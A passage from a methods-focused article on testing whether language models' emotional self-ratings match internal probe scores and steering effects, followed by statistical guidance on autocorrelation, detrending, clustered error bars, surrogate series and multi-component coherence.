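Copying also allows comparisons that are impossible with people. An experimenter can ask two differently worded questions at the same point, or ask about something unrelated to emotion and see whether the activations change just as much.

Later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so a question added at the end of a conversation can't change the probe scores of the reply above it. However, the rating comes from activations that the model computes after reading the question, so the question can affect the rating even when it is asked in a copy of the conversation.

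### From ten probabilities to one rating

Before a model produces its answer, it assigns a number called a logit to every token it could produce. A higher logit means a higher probability. The same digit may exist as several tokens, for instance with and without a space in front. To calculate the expected rating, Martorell and Bianchi first combine the logits l_t of all the tokens T_i that stand for digit i:

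w_i = Σ exp(l_t), summed over the tokens t in T_i

They then turn these weights into probabilities for the ten digits and take the average:

P(i) = w_i / (w_0 + w_1 + … + w_9)

expected rating = 0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + … + 9·P(9)

The scale ends at 9 so that every rating is a single digit, because "10" may begin with the same token as "1".

The obvious alternative is to record only the most likely digit. An invented example shows what that loses.

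| Turn | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Most likely digit | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .40 | .50 | .10 | 7 | 6.70 |
| 5 | .10 | .50 | .40 | 7 | 7.30 |
| 6 | .05 | .45 | .50 | 8 | 7.45 |

The expected rating rises by 0.6 from turn 1 to turn 5, while the most likely digit stays the same. From turn 5 to turn 6, the most likely digit rises by a full point, although the expected rating rises by only 0.15.

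Real ratings vary even less. In the first version of the study, the most likely digit for LLaMA 3.2 3B took an average of 1.1 to 3.9 different values, depending on the question. For the question about focus, this digit was the same in all 40 conversations from turn 4 to turn 10, so no correlation can be computed for those turns.

Martorell and Bianchi compared three kinds of rating by their entropy, which measures how widely the values are spread. Entropy was 0.03 to 1.1 bits for the most likely digit, 0.68 to 2.1 for a sampled digit, and 3.1 to 3.7 for the expected rating. The gain is real but somewhat inflated by the number of categories used. Ten categories allow at most 3.3 bits, so the expected ratings must have been sorted into more than ten. A wide spread also doesn't show that the extra variation is related to emotion.

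Two checks should accompany every expected rating. The first is the total probability of the digits, since the formula ignores everything else. If a model gives a probability of .9 to starting a sentence with "As" and .1 to the digits, the expected rating covers only a tenth of the probability. In the newest version, Gemma 1B began only 48% of its answers about focus with a digit when the researchers steered its activations. The second check is the shape of the distribution. A model that answers "2" half the time and "8" the other half has an expected rating of 5, which it never gives as an answer.

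### Before and after the question

*Don't Ask* tested eight models: LLaMA with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Gemma with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion, and Qwen with 7 billion. At every turn of each model's 100 conversations, the researchers asked for self-ratings of wellbeing (happy or sad), interest (interested or bored), focus (focused or distracted) and impulsivity (impulsive or planning). This gave 32,000 ratings across 32 model-concept pairs.

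The probe scores came from four positions. One was an average over the model's latest reply before the rating question. The other three came from single tokens: at the start of that reply, at the start of the answer to the rating question, and at the start of the next reply in the original conversation, which doesn't include the rating question.

The table gives the average association for the eight models. A value of .11 means that when the probe score is one standard deviation higher, the rating is .11 standard deviations higher, after removing the general trend over the ten turns.

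| Concept | Latest reply (average) | Start of latest reply | Start of the answer | Start of next reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | .11 | .14 | .33 | .04 |
| Interest | .02 | .04 | .27 | −.02 |
| Focus | .03 | .02 | .09 | .03 |
| Impulsivity | .03 | .02 | .09 | .01 |

Probe scores taken before the question had almost no relationship with the ratings. For scores taken after it, the relationship was moderate for wellbeing and interest and still weak for the other two. Across all 32 combinations, probe scores from the latest reply explained 1.0% of the variance in ratings within conversations, while scores from the start of the answer explained 8.4%. The second column shows that the increase doesn't come from using a single token.

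The averages don't show the large differences between models. For interest in LLaMA 8B, the association rose from .11 before the question to .88 after it. For wellbeing in Gemma 12B, it fell from .18 to −.08, though the second value isn't significant.

#### How far the question moves the probe score

Martorell and Bianchi also measured how much the rating question changed the probe score. They compared the score at the start of the answer with the score at the start of the next reply, where the model had read an ordinary user message instead. The median difference was 3.1 standard deviations. On average, the scores moved towards sad, bored, distracted and impulsive.

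The question's emotional content had little to do with the change in probe scores. Questions about length, formality, the user, and the assistant in the third person moved the scores about as far and, on average, in the same direction. One possible explanation is the answer format. The probes learned their directions from full replies, and a model about to output a bare number is doing something very different from one about to write a friendly reply.

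An equal shift in every score would leave r unchanged, but the self-rating question changes which turns have high scores as well as the average. In the original conversations, scores at the start of one reply correlated with scores at the start of the next at .41 to .58, depending on the concept. Scores at the start of the answer to the self-rating question correlated with scores at the start of the next reply at only .00 to .17, even though the answer and the next reply both follow the same reply.

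The earlier conversation still has some effect after the question asking for a rating. The correlation between ratings and scores at the start of the answer rose from .14 in the first turn to .30 in the last four turns, which would be hard to explain if the question erased the effect of everything before it.

The rating is also related specifically to the activations that its own question produces. The wellbeing score's association with the wellbeing rating from the same turn was .33 after the wellbeing question, but .07 when the researchers asked about length and took the score at the start of that answer.

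### When the probe score measures the rating itself

At the start of its answer, the model is computing the probabilities of the rating digits. A probe score taken there comes from the same activations as the rating, so the two can correlate even if the activations before the question had no effect on either.

Suppose that the activations at this position differ slightly between two conversations, by a list of amounts d. The probe score then differs by v · d, where v is the probe direction. The expected rating differs by about g · d, where g lists how strongly each activation affects the rating. If the activations vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between score and rating is

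r = v · g / (|v| |g|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. For example, with only two activations, a probe direction of (1, 0), and effects on the rating of (3, 4), r is 3/5 = .6. Real activations are not independent, so the exact value would differ, but any overlap between the directions tends to produce a correlation. The calculation does not involve emotion or anything from before the question.

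The human equivalent would be to record muscle activity in the hand that turns the dial. It would correlate beautifully with the ratings.

One way to test for this is to reverse the question and ask how sad the model is. Conversations with higher probe scores should then get lower numbers if the score follows the meaning, but still get higher ones if it follows the size of the digit. The first version of the study included a different reversal, which can't test this. The researchers built two of the four probes with the poles swapped and then changed the sign of the scores back. Swapping the poles only flips the sign of the probe direction, so the final scores are the same as without the swap.

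If a score at the start of the answer measured the state the question asks about, each rating should correlate most strongly with its own probe. In the newest version, this was true in 9 of 32 cases, and random pairing of ratings and probes would give 8. In LLaMA 3B, for example, the focus rating had an association of .67 with the wellbeing probe and .03 with the focus probe. The sizes of the associations favoured the matching probe slightly more than chance would, but similarity between the probes explained little of the rest.

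Martorell and Bianchi mention that Anthropic compared a model's self-rated sentiment with emotion probe scores and found at most moderate correlations. Anthropic reported this in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. It took the probe scores after the question, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that the model was reporting a state it was in before the question.

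### Steering before and after the question

Steering seems to offer stronger evidence because it changes the activations directly. Martorell and Bianchi added each probe direction to the activations throughout the copied conversation, the question and the start of the answer. In 25 of 32 cases, the rating moved significantly in the expected direction, and in two it moved the opposite way. Switching from steering towards the low pole to steering towards the high pole changed the rating by an average of 2.1 points for wellbeing and about 1 point for each of the others.

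But this includes the position where the model computes the rating. Adding a multiple of v there changes the expected rating in proportion to v · g, the same overlap as before. Almost any direction overlaps with g a little, so random directions should move the rating too, and they did in tests on LLaMA 1B and 3B. The probe direction moved the rating more than any of the 20 random directions in four of eight cases. For ratings of interest in LLaMA 1B, more than half of the random directions had a larger effect than the probe direction.

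The researchers steered LLaMA 3B on only parts of the text to find out where steering has its effect. The table shows the change in rating points.

| Concept | Everywhere | Only before the question | Only from the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Apart from focus, steering before the question had almost no effect on the ratings. Steering only the latest reply changed them by at most 0.05 points, although it moved the probe scores over that reply by 9 to 16 times their normal standard deviation.

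This is the study's best evidence that the ratings don't report the earlier state, and it goes beyond correlation. But it comes from one small model, and such an extreme push may produce activations that later steps can't use. Earlier activations can matter a lot in other settings, as they did in Beckmann and Butlin's experiment with Qwen.

### Other explanations for the weak association

A weak correlation could mean that the probes don't work, so the researchers tested them in two ways. First, another language model compared replies steered towards opposite poles and picked the intended one in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and concept. Second, the researchers told the models mid-conversation to reply as happily or as sadly as possible, then removed the instruction and computed the scores. Scores were higher for the high pole in all 32 cases, and the difference was significant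 in 31.

These tests use extreme contrasts. A probe that separates the happiest possible reply from the saddest may still be poor at ranking ten ordinary replies about meal planning. Random error in the probe scores would also lower the correlation, but reducing it from .5 to .11 would take a lot of error, because the product of the two reliabilities would have to be about .05.

Timing could be another problem, since the question is about how the model feels now and the probe score is for the reply it has just finished. The researchers therefore also asked how the model had felt while writing that reply, which raised the association by at most .05.

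The model's self-ratings may depend more on the conversation as a whole than on the assistant's state. Their association with its ratings of the user was .27 to .38, and their association with its ratings of "the assistant" in the third person was only slightly higher, at .31 to .44. For focus, the self-rating was closer to the rating of the user. A model that judges the general mood of a text would give similar ratings to everyone in it.

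For wellbeing, interest and focus, self-ratings rose over the conversation (by 0.46 to 0.86 points) while probe scores fell. The model would therefore seem increasingly happy to a user who saw only the ratings. For impulsivity, both rose. Probe scores changed most between the first two turns, but the average scores for wellbeing and interest still fell when turn 1 was excluded. When the researchers left the trends in, the association before the question was significantly positive in 7 of 32 cases and significantly negative in 11.

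Larger models were no better at reporting the earlier state. Each doubling in size changed the association before the question by about .01 in the LLaMA family and by almost nothing in the Gemma family. In larger models, however, the question shifted the probe scores less, ratings of different concepts were less alike, and self-ratings differed more clearly from ratings of the user.

All eight models date from 2024 and 2025 and are small by current standards. The largest has 27 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in the most capable models of late 2026. The users were simulated, no conversation lasted more than ten turns, and every question required a single-digit answer. Asking for a full reply might disturb the activations less.

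### Why the first version reached the opposite conclusion

In March 2026, the first version of the study concluded that self-ratings track a model's internal states. Both versions average the probe score over the reply before the question, and both use the expected rating from a copied conversation. Their results for the same model, LLaMA 3B, are nevertheless far apart, and a change in when the probe scores were taken doesn't explain the difference.

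| Concept | First version (rank correlation) | Newest version (association before the question) |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | .68 | .06 |
| Interest | .76 | .02 |
| Focus | .40 | .01 |
| Impulsivity | .51 | .02 |

A rank correlation uses only the order of the values. The newest figures are slopes, so the columns aren't on quite the same scale, but the difference in scale can't explain a gap this large. None of the four newest figures differs significantly from zero.

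Several things changed between the versions:

| | First version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly LLaMA 3B, with further tests on four others | Eight models |
| Conversations per model | 40 on everyday topics | 100, of which 40 were on everyday topics and 40 on topics meant to evoke one pole |
| Length of replies | "Very brief" | Up to five sentences |
| Probe direction | Difference between the averages for the two poles | The same difference, with each coordinate divided by its variation within the poles |
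| Main statistic | One correlation over all 400 turns | A slope with the trend over turns removed |

The main correlation in the first version pools all conversations, so it reflects differences between topics as well as changes within a conversation. It also reflects any trend across turns that the two measures share.

Neither the trend nor the pooling of turns can fully explain the difference between the first and newest versions' results. The first version also correlated ratings with probe scores across the 40 conversations one turn at a time, so that no trend could contribute, and the correlations at turn 1 were .52, .55, .26 and .65. In a similar analysis in the newest version, averaged over all eight models and four concepts, the correlation at turn 1 is only .13. Putting the trends back into the newest data doesn't reproduce the earlier results either, because more of the associations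 are then negative than positive.

The models, conversations and probes also differ, and their effects are hard to separate. LLaMA 3B's probe scores for interest and focus rose over the conversation in the first version but fell in the newest. Applying the new probes to the old conversations, and the old probes to the new ones, would show how much the probes and conversations each contributed.

The first version also reported that the relationship became stronger with size, with rank correlations of .93 for wellbeing and .96 for interest in LLaMA 8B. In the newest version, the same model has associations of .07 and .11 before the question. Even in the first version, the pattern didn't extend to the other two concepts, focus and impulsivity, for which the 8B model had correlations of −.23 and .07.

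The first version also reported that steering LLaMA 3B towards "focused" improved its reports of wellbeing. The probe score explained 30% of the variance in the ratings at the strongest steering towards "distracted" and 76% at the strongest steering towards "focused". But the steering also made the probe scores and the ratings more spread out. Correlations rise when the underlying values are more spread out and the noise stays the same, so the model may not have become better at reporting its state.

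## Correcting for trends and for measurements that depend on each other

Self-ratings and probe scores tend to drift over a conversation, and their values at one turn resemble those at the turn before. Two series that both follow a trend correlate even when they are unrelated, so the correlation itself is misleading. When neighbouring values resemble each other, the correlation can be right on average, but the usual formulas make it look much more certain than it is.

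### Marriages, mortality and mice

*Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) gives the classic example. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate both fell, and the two series correlate at .95. If the 46 pairs were independent and the true correlation were zero, the standard error would be .147, so the observed value is more than six standard errors from zero. Yule still considered the correlation a fluke that would disappear over a much longer period.

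To show how such flukes arise, Yule took two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart, which correlate at zero over a full cycle. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to +1 or −1, the values furthest from the full-cycle value of zero. *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, in The Transmitter, describes a more recent example, a satirical 2021 study in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

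In a coherence experiment, a trend common to all conversations can bias the average correlation between two measures, whereas drifts that go up in some conversations and down in others produce positive and negative correlations that cancel out. Suppose two unrelated measures each have independent noise and rise by two standard deviations of that noise over ten turns. The trend makes up 29% of the variance of each measure, so they correlate at about .29. If one rises and the other falls, they correlate at about −.29. Adding more conversations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

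### How many independent observations a series contains

The simplest model of autocorrelation is a first-order series, in which each value keeps a fixed fraction of the previous value's distance from the average and adds fresh random noise. That fraction is the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation of the series with itself one step earlier. If it is a for one series and b for the other, the effective sample size for their correlation is approximately

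n_eff = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

The statistician Bartlett proposed this correction in 1935, according to *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019). It is derived by multiplying the two series' autocorrelations at each lag and adding up the products. If both series are first-order, with lag-one autocorrelations a and b, their autocorrelations at lag k are aᵏ and bᵏ, and the product is (ab)ᵏ. The products sum to (1 + ab)/(1 − ab) over lags in both directions, which is the factor by which autocorrelation increases the variance of a chance correlation.

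For 500 tokens with both autocorrelations at .9, ab is .81 and

n_eff = 500 × .19/1.81 ≈ 52

A correlation of .2 would have a p-value of about .000007 with 500 independent tokens, but about .16 with 52, which is not significant.

| a | b | Effective observations out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| .95 | .95 | 26 |
| .9 | .9 | 52 |
| .9 | .5 | 190 |
| .5 | .5 | 300 |
| .9 | 0 | 500 |

Chance correlations get large when a run of high values in one series happens to coincide with a run in the other. If one series has no runs, autocorrelation in the other doesn't make chance correlations larger, which explains the last row.

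The approximation holds under several conditions, and data from language models can break all of them:

- **Both series are stationary**, meaning that their average, spread and autocorrelation stay the same throughout. A trend violates this. It also pushes a and b towards 1, so the formula reduces the sample size but leaves the misleading correlation in place.
- **The autocorrelation fades as aᵏ.** In a numbered list, a probe score may rise and fall with every item, so distant tokens resemble each other more than the formula allows.
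- **The true correlation is zero at every lag.** The formula therefore suits a test against zero better than a confidence interval around a strong correlation.
- **The series is long enough to estimate a and b.** With ten turns, an autocorrelation of .5 comes out at about half that on average, which makes the correction too weak.

A more general version uses the measured autocorrelation at every lag instead of aᵏ. Estimates at long lags are mostly noise, so the experimenter has to choose a lag beyond which to ignore them. Afyouni and colleagues developed a further version for series that really are related, though it still requires stationarity. To test it, they correlated activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain. About six of these correlations should have been significant by chance. About 40 were significant under the ordinary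 test and three under theirs.

### What happened to 81 significant results

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, examined how often this matters in 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots (ChatGPT, Deepseek, Gemini and Claude). The conversations contained 11,639 turn pairs, each a user message and its reply, and ranged from 11 to 507 pairs in length. Claude Opus 4.6 gave every pair three yes-or-no labels, including whether the reply was manipulative. Schessl then tested whether 66 measures of the text correlated with the labels. Turn-by-turn coherence data have the same structure, although the study did not concern emotion.

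Autocorrelation depended heavily on how a measure was built. Several of the measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

| Type of measure | Lag-one autocorrelation | Effective turn pairs out of 11,639 |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals | .928 | 435 |
| Averages over the last 20 turns | .910 | 549 |
| Normalised running totals | .710 | 1,974 |
| Vocabulary and structure | .500 | 3,880 |
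| Distance from a reference point | .450 | 4,415 |
| Change in a running total | .438 | 4,540 |
| Measures modelled on thermodynamic cycles | .350 | 5,603 |
| Consistency of direction | .206 | 7,663 |
| Similarity by file compression | .105 | 9,426 |
| Distance from the previous turn's embedding | .057 | 10,394 |

Researchers should calculate each turn's score from that turn alone, because a probe score averaged over the whole transcript so far would be highly autocorrelated even if the model's activations were not.

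Schessl's correction uses two methods. One reduces the sample size n to n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the measure's average lag-one autocorrelation. The other resamples whole conversations 2,000 times. A result counts as significant only if it reaches the 5% level by both methods. When Schessl treated all turns as independent, 81 associations were significant after correction for multiple testing. The two methods removed 34 of these (42%), leaving 47. For the manipulation label alone, 27 of 44 associations remained significant.

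Schessl set aside 50 conversations to check the findings from the other 152. Of the 44 results that passed the correction, 25 (57%) replicated in the set-aside conversations, compared with 9 of the 30 (30%) that failed it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the higher replication rate comes from handling autocorrelation in particular, because any stricter threshold would favour stronger associations, which replicate more often anyway.

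The 42% is a poor estimate of how many turn-level findings are false. A result that loses significance may still be real. The sample-size formula also ignores the labels' autocorrelation, so it is too strict unless the labels hardly ever change. If the labels had an autocorrelation of .5, the two-series formula would give the running totals about 4,260 effective pairs, compared with Schessl's 435. Labels assigned at random to each turn have no autocorrelation, so their false-positive rate would stay near 5%, not rise to about 70% as Schessl claims.

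Resampling conversations could also cause an error in the other direction, because it treats them as independent. There were only five users, and conversations with the same person probably resemble each other.

Whether a result stayed significant after the correction also didn't closely track its autocorrelation. All three significant results for averages over 20 turns stayed significant, but neither of the two for file compression did. A strong effect can stay significant even when the correction greatly reduces the effective sample size. For example, smoothing one measure doubled its correlation with the manipulation label from .08 to .16, but raised its autocorrelation from .06 to .70. The 95% interval was .12 to .20 with the correction and .14 to .18 without it. Smoothing can therefore be worthwhile in a coherence experiment, as long as the error bars account for the added autocorrelation.

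Corrections of any kind are still rare. In a survey of 30 papers with turn-level statistics, Schessl found that 26 ignored the dependence between turns.

### Removing the turn average

The most direct remedy for a common trend is to subtract it. For each component, and separately for each model:

1. Subtract each conversation's average from its ten values.
2. Average the results over all conversations at turn 1, then at turn 2, and so on.
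3. Subtract each turn's average from every conversation's value at that turn.

Here is an example with two conversations.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A: rating, probe score | 2, 5 | 5, 4 | 8, 3 |
| Conversation B: rating, probe score | 4, 7 | 5, 4 | 6, 1 |
| Turn average: rating, probe score | 3, 6 | 5, 4 | 7, 2 |

Ratings rise and probe scores fall in both conversations, so the within-subject correlation is −1 in each. After the experimenter removes the turn averages, A's pairs are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and B's are the same in reverse order. The correlation is now +1 because A has both the larger rise in ratings and the smaller fall in probe scores.

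This procedure removes whatever all the conversations have in common at a given turn and keeps every difference between them in how the measures change. It does not correct for autocorrelation.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi go further by using a multilevel model with a common curve for the ratings, which changes quickly at first and then levels off. The model lets this curve be steeper or flatter in each conversation. This protects against drift specific to one conversation, but it also gives less weight to slow changes that the rating and the probe score share within that conversation. In the example above, fitting a separate straight line to each conversation would leave no variation to correlate.

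### Differencing

Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous turn, so a series of 4, 5, 7 becomes 1, 2. This turns a straight-line trend into a constant, which has no effect on r. Schessl recommends differencing, and it lowered the autocorrelation of the study's strongest running total from .93 to .12.

Differencing keeps fast changes but removes most of the slow ones. It also increases noise, because each difference contains the noise of two measurements. Suppose both components share a slow signal with an autocorrelation of .9 and as much variance as the noise. The original values would correlate at .5, but their differences would correlate at only .09, and an experimenter could easily conclude that there was no coherence.

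Differencing can even create dependence. If the ratings from ten turns are independent, neighbouring differences correlate at −.5 because they share a turn. The nine differences then carry about as much information as six independent observations. Differencing suits running totals and questions about sudden changes, but it is a poor default for ten noisy ratings.

Prewhitening is a gentler version that subtracts only the part of each value that the previous values predict. It works if the model of the autocorrelation is accurate. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) applied a first-order version to simulated slow signals and still found too many false positives.

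### Clustered error bars and resampled conversations

An experimenter can also leave the data alone and correct only the uncertainty. Clustered error bars allow any pattern of dependence between turns within a conversation, and assume only that different conversations are independent. For a slope relating ratings to probe scores, the steps are:

1. Fit the line and record each turn's residual, e, the part of the rating that the line doesn't explain.
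2. Multiply it by the probe score's deviation from its average, x.
3. Add up these products within each conversation and square the total.
4. Add the squares over all conversations, take the square root, and divide by the sum of all the x².

As a formula,

SE = √[Σ_c (Σ_t x_ct·e_ct)²] / Σx²

where c stands for the conversation and t for the turn. If the products within a conversation are unrelated, they partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all have the same sign, they add up and the error bar widens.

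*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied the same principle to average test scores. One reading test had 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another test it was only 10% larger, so the experimenter has to calculate it for each test. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates it for ordinary evaluation scores.

Resampling whole conversations, a form of the bootstrap, serves the same purpose for statistics that have no convenient formula. The experimenter draws 100 conversations at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates any turn averages and then the correlation. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The experimenter draws whole conversations because drawing individual turns would destroy their order, and with it the autocorrelation, and give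 intervals that are too narrow.

The unit should be the largest group whose members share something. Martorell and Bianchi, for instance, resampled topics and kept the eight models' conversations on each topic together, so their intervals apply to new topics but not to new models. Both methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than about 30 units, and neither method removes a trend.

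### Surrogate series

A surrogate series is an artificial or borrowed series that resembles a real one but has no genuine link to the other component. It shows how large a correlation can get by chance, given the autocorrelation in the data. The basic procedure is to calculate the real correlation, replace one component with a surrogate, recalculate, and repeat, say, 999 times. The p-value is

p = (number of surrogate correlations at least as large as the real one + 1)/(999 + 1)

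How good a surrogate is depends on which properties of the original data it preserves. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) compares several kinds of surrogate.

| Surrogate | Keeps | Destroys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same series with its moments shuffled | The values | Order, autocorrelation and pairing | Far too many false positives |
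| Series from another conversation | Order, autocorrelation and any common trend | Pairing | Needs several comparable conversations |
| Same series shifted in time, with the ends cut off | Order and autocorrelation | Alignment | Needs a long series, at least one of the two being stationary |
| Same series shifted in a circle | Most of the order | Alignment | The end joins the beginning with a jump |
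| Same series split into waves that shift at random | The strength of each rhythm | Alignment and shape | Fails for many irregular series |

Harris simulated ten neurons and an unrelated behaviour, all drifting slowly over 200 trials. The ordinary test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Time shifts with the ends cut off gave false positives in about 3% of simulations, while circular shifts and randomly shifted waves gave far too many.

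For ten-turn conversations, the best choice is usually to make surrogates by pairing the ratings from one conversation with the probe scores from another by the same model, turn 1 with turn 1. This takes at least five conversations, since five give 120 possible ways to pair ratings with scores and four give only 24. A trend common to the conversations remains in the surrogates, so it can't make the real correlation differ from the surrogate ones. For example, if ratings rise while scores fall, the real correlation might be −.1 and the surrogate ones around −.3, which would be evidence of positive coherence on top of opposite trends. Whether the paired conversations should share a topic is a separate decision about the effect of the stimulus.

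A single long text requires a test based on time shifts. In Yuan and Shou's version, the experimenter cuts 19 tokens from each end of one series and compares it with the other series at shifts from −19 to +19. The result is significant at the 5% level only if the correlation without a shift is higher than all 38 others. The test is this strict because neighbouring shifts give nearly the same correlation and so don't count as separate comparisons. Yuan and Shou prove that the test keeps false positives below 5% if one series is stationary. It has lower power than several other tests when the relationship is a simple linear one.

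### When the trend is the emotion

One objection to removing trends is that an emotion is itself a change over time. If a conversation gradually becomes more hopeful, and the probe score and the self-rating both rise, that slow rise may be the coherence the experimenter was looking for, and removing it could leave only noise.

Everyone in a human film study watches the same scenes, so subtracting the group's average at each second would remove most of the response to the funny and sad parts. The standard procedure in human studies does not subtract this average. A language model's correlation is therefore not comparable to the human figure of .49 if it was calculated after subtracting the average at each turn.

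A film that goes from funny to sad and back gives two components of emotion several chances to move in different directions, while a steady rise gives them only one. Any two measures that drift will drift in the same direction about half the time, and a hundred conversations with the same drift aren't a hundred independent pieces of evidence that the measures are linked. The drift could simply come from the growing length of the context.

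The same caution applies to evidence against coherence. Martorell and Bianchi found that ratings and probe scores drifted in opposite directions, which they argue would not be expected if both followed the same state. Their argument is reasonable, but the eight models shared the same topics and the same simulated user, so the agreement between the models is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

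If every conversation has the same trend, no statistical correction can tell a shared emotional rise from two unrelated drifts. The experimenter can separate them by varying the direction of the conversations. For example, a random half could become gradually sadder and the other half gradually happier. If the components are coherent, both should fall in the sadder conversations and rise in the happier ones. The average at each turn across conversations would then be roughly flat, so subtracting it would leave the slow emotional changes in the data. Harris also concludes that randomising one of the series is the most reliable approach. Randomising the direction of the conversations can show that both components respond to it, but not that one component tracks the other.

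With existing data, it is best to report the correlation twice, once with the trend left in and once with the turn average subtracted, and to decide in advance which result answers the question. If coherence disappears when the turn average is subtracted, the only evidence for it was one shared trend.

### More conversations, more turns or more completions

Suppose an experimenter can afford 1,000 replies from one model and wants its average within-conversation correlation. The replies can go into more topics, more turns per conversation, or more completions, which here means running the whole conversation on a topic again. With N topics, K runs of each and T turns per run, the variance of the estimate is roughly

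V_topic/N + V_run/(NK) + V_turn/(NK)

V_topic is the variance in true coherence between topics, V_run is the variance between runs on the same topic, and V_turn is the error from having only T turns. For independent turns, V_turn is about (1 − r²)²/(T − 1). The table assumes r = .5, V_topic = .03 and V_run = .01.

| Topics | Runs per topic | Turns | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | .032 |
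| 50 | 1 | 20 | .037 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | .047 |
| 20 | 1 | 50 | .051 |

Adding topics works best because it reduces every term in the formula, while adding runs or turns leaves V_topic/N unchanged. Autocorrelation further reduces the value of the longer conversations. Two hundred conversations of five turns would do slightly better according to the formula (.030), but the approximation is poor for so few turns, and an emotion has little time to develop in them. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for another statistic, finding that one response per prompt gives the lowest variance when the total number of responses is fixed.

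Costs can change the answer. A new topic may need someone to write it and check that it evokes the intended emotion. A new prompt also costs computing time, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out, because the model has to process it once, while further completions can reuse that work. The best number of runs per topic is approximately

K = √[(cost of a new topic/cost of a run) × (variance within topics/variance between topics)]

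Suppose preparing a topic takes as many resources as ten runs, and the other numbers are as before. The variance within topics for ten-turn conversations is .01 + .0625 = .0725, so K = √(10 × .0725/.03), or about 5 runs per topic. With the resources for 300 runs, we could prepare 20 topics and run each five times, for a standard error of .047. One run on each of 27 topics would give .062, and 20 runs on each of ten topics would give .058.

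These calculations are for estimating an average over topics. Testing whether two components vary together when the prompt stays the same requires several completions per prompt, and looking for a delay between components requires longer conversations.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between prompts. Using the expected rating avoids the randomness of a sampled digit without either problem.

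## Handling more than two components at once

An experiment that records self-ratings, expressed text and probe scores produces three pairwise correlations, and one with 15 measures produces 105. The experimenter can report each pair separately or combine all the measures into one index of how closely they vary together. With a language model, both options can mislead if several measures come from the same activations.

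### One index or several pairs

In psychologist Klaus Scherer's component process model (*The dynamic architecture of emotion*, 2009), an emotion is an episode in which all or most of five systems change in synchrony because the organism has judged an event relevant to its major concerns. The systems are appraisal, bodily response, the urge to act, expression and feeling. A link between only two of them isn't enough for an emotion under this definition, so it seems to call for a single index of synchrony across the systems.

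Mauss and colleagues nevertheless recommend measuring coherence separately for each pair of components. A person's feelings may track their bodily responses closely but their facial expressions hardly at all, and the two kinds of coherence may serve different purposes. A single index hides such differences. If three pairs correlate at .9, 0 and 0, their average is .3, the same as if all three correlated at .3. The strict latent view predicts that all pairs cohere about equally, and testing that requires the separate correlations.

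Comparing components in pairs can miss some relationships. Suppose that self-rating, text and probe score can each be high or low, and that the probe score is high when the other two match and low when they don't. If all four combinations of rating and text are equally common, every pair has a correlation of zero, even though any two components determine the third. Theories of emotion describe a different kind of synchrony, in which all the components rise and fall together. Every pair will show that, so comparing pairs is a sensible default even for testing Scherer's definition.

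The three pairwise correlations among three components aren't independent, because each component appears in two of them. If A correlates with B at .9 and B with C at .9, A and C must correlate at .62 or more. Weaker correlations constrain each other far less. With the human averages of .49 for feeling and behaviour and .28 for feeling and physiology, the correlation between behaviour and physiology could be anywhere from −.70 to .97. An experimenter therefore has to measure that correlation too, and should resample whole conversations to get intervals for all three together.

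### Correlation networks

Hsieh, Ferrer and colleagues (2010), in *A Network Approach for Evaluating Coherence in Multivariate Systems*, treated 15 psychophysiological signals from people watching emotional films as one network. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Summarise each signal's time series with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which describes how well a cutoff separates two sets of values.
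2. Calculate a rank correlation for each pair of signals.
3. Build a network in which the signals are the nodes and the correlations determine the links.
4. Measure how efficiently a signal introduced at one node would spread to the others.

The study defines coherence as how efficiently a network transmits between any two of its nodes. The network had three clusters with strong links inside each, and transmission was still efficient across the whole network. Coherence was higher for intense films than for neutral ones.

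The clusters are useful, and a single index would not show them. The efficiency score is harder to interpret, since two signals may be correlated only because both respond to the film, without anything passing between them.

With self-rating, text and one probe, a network has three nodes and three links, so it adds almost nothing to a list of three correlations. It becomes useful with many measures, but then the length of the series matters. In a ten-turn conversation, a correlation must exceed .63 to be significant at the 5% level, and about five of the 105 links between 15 unrelated measures would do so by chance. Some networks use partial correlations, which hold all the other measures constant. These can't be calculated in the usual way for 15 measures and ten turns, because there are more measures than observations.

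A hundred such conversations are enough to estimate a network if the experimenter subtracts each conversation's averages from its turns and then pools the turns. The network then describes the typical conversation rather than any particular one.

### Recurrence across several series

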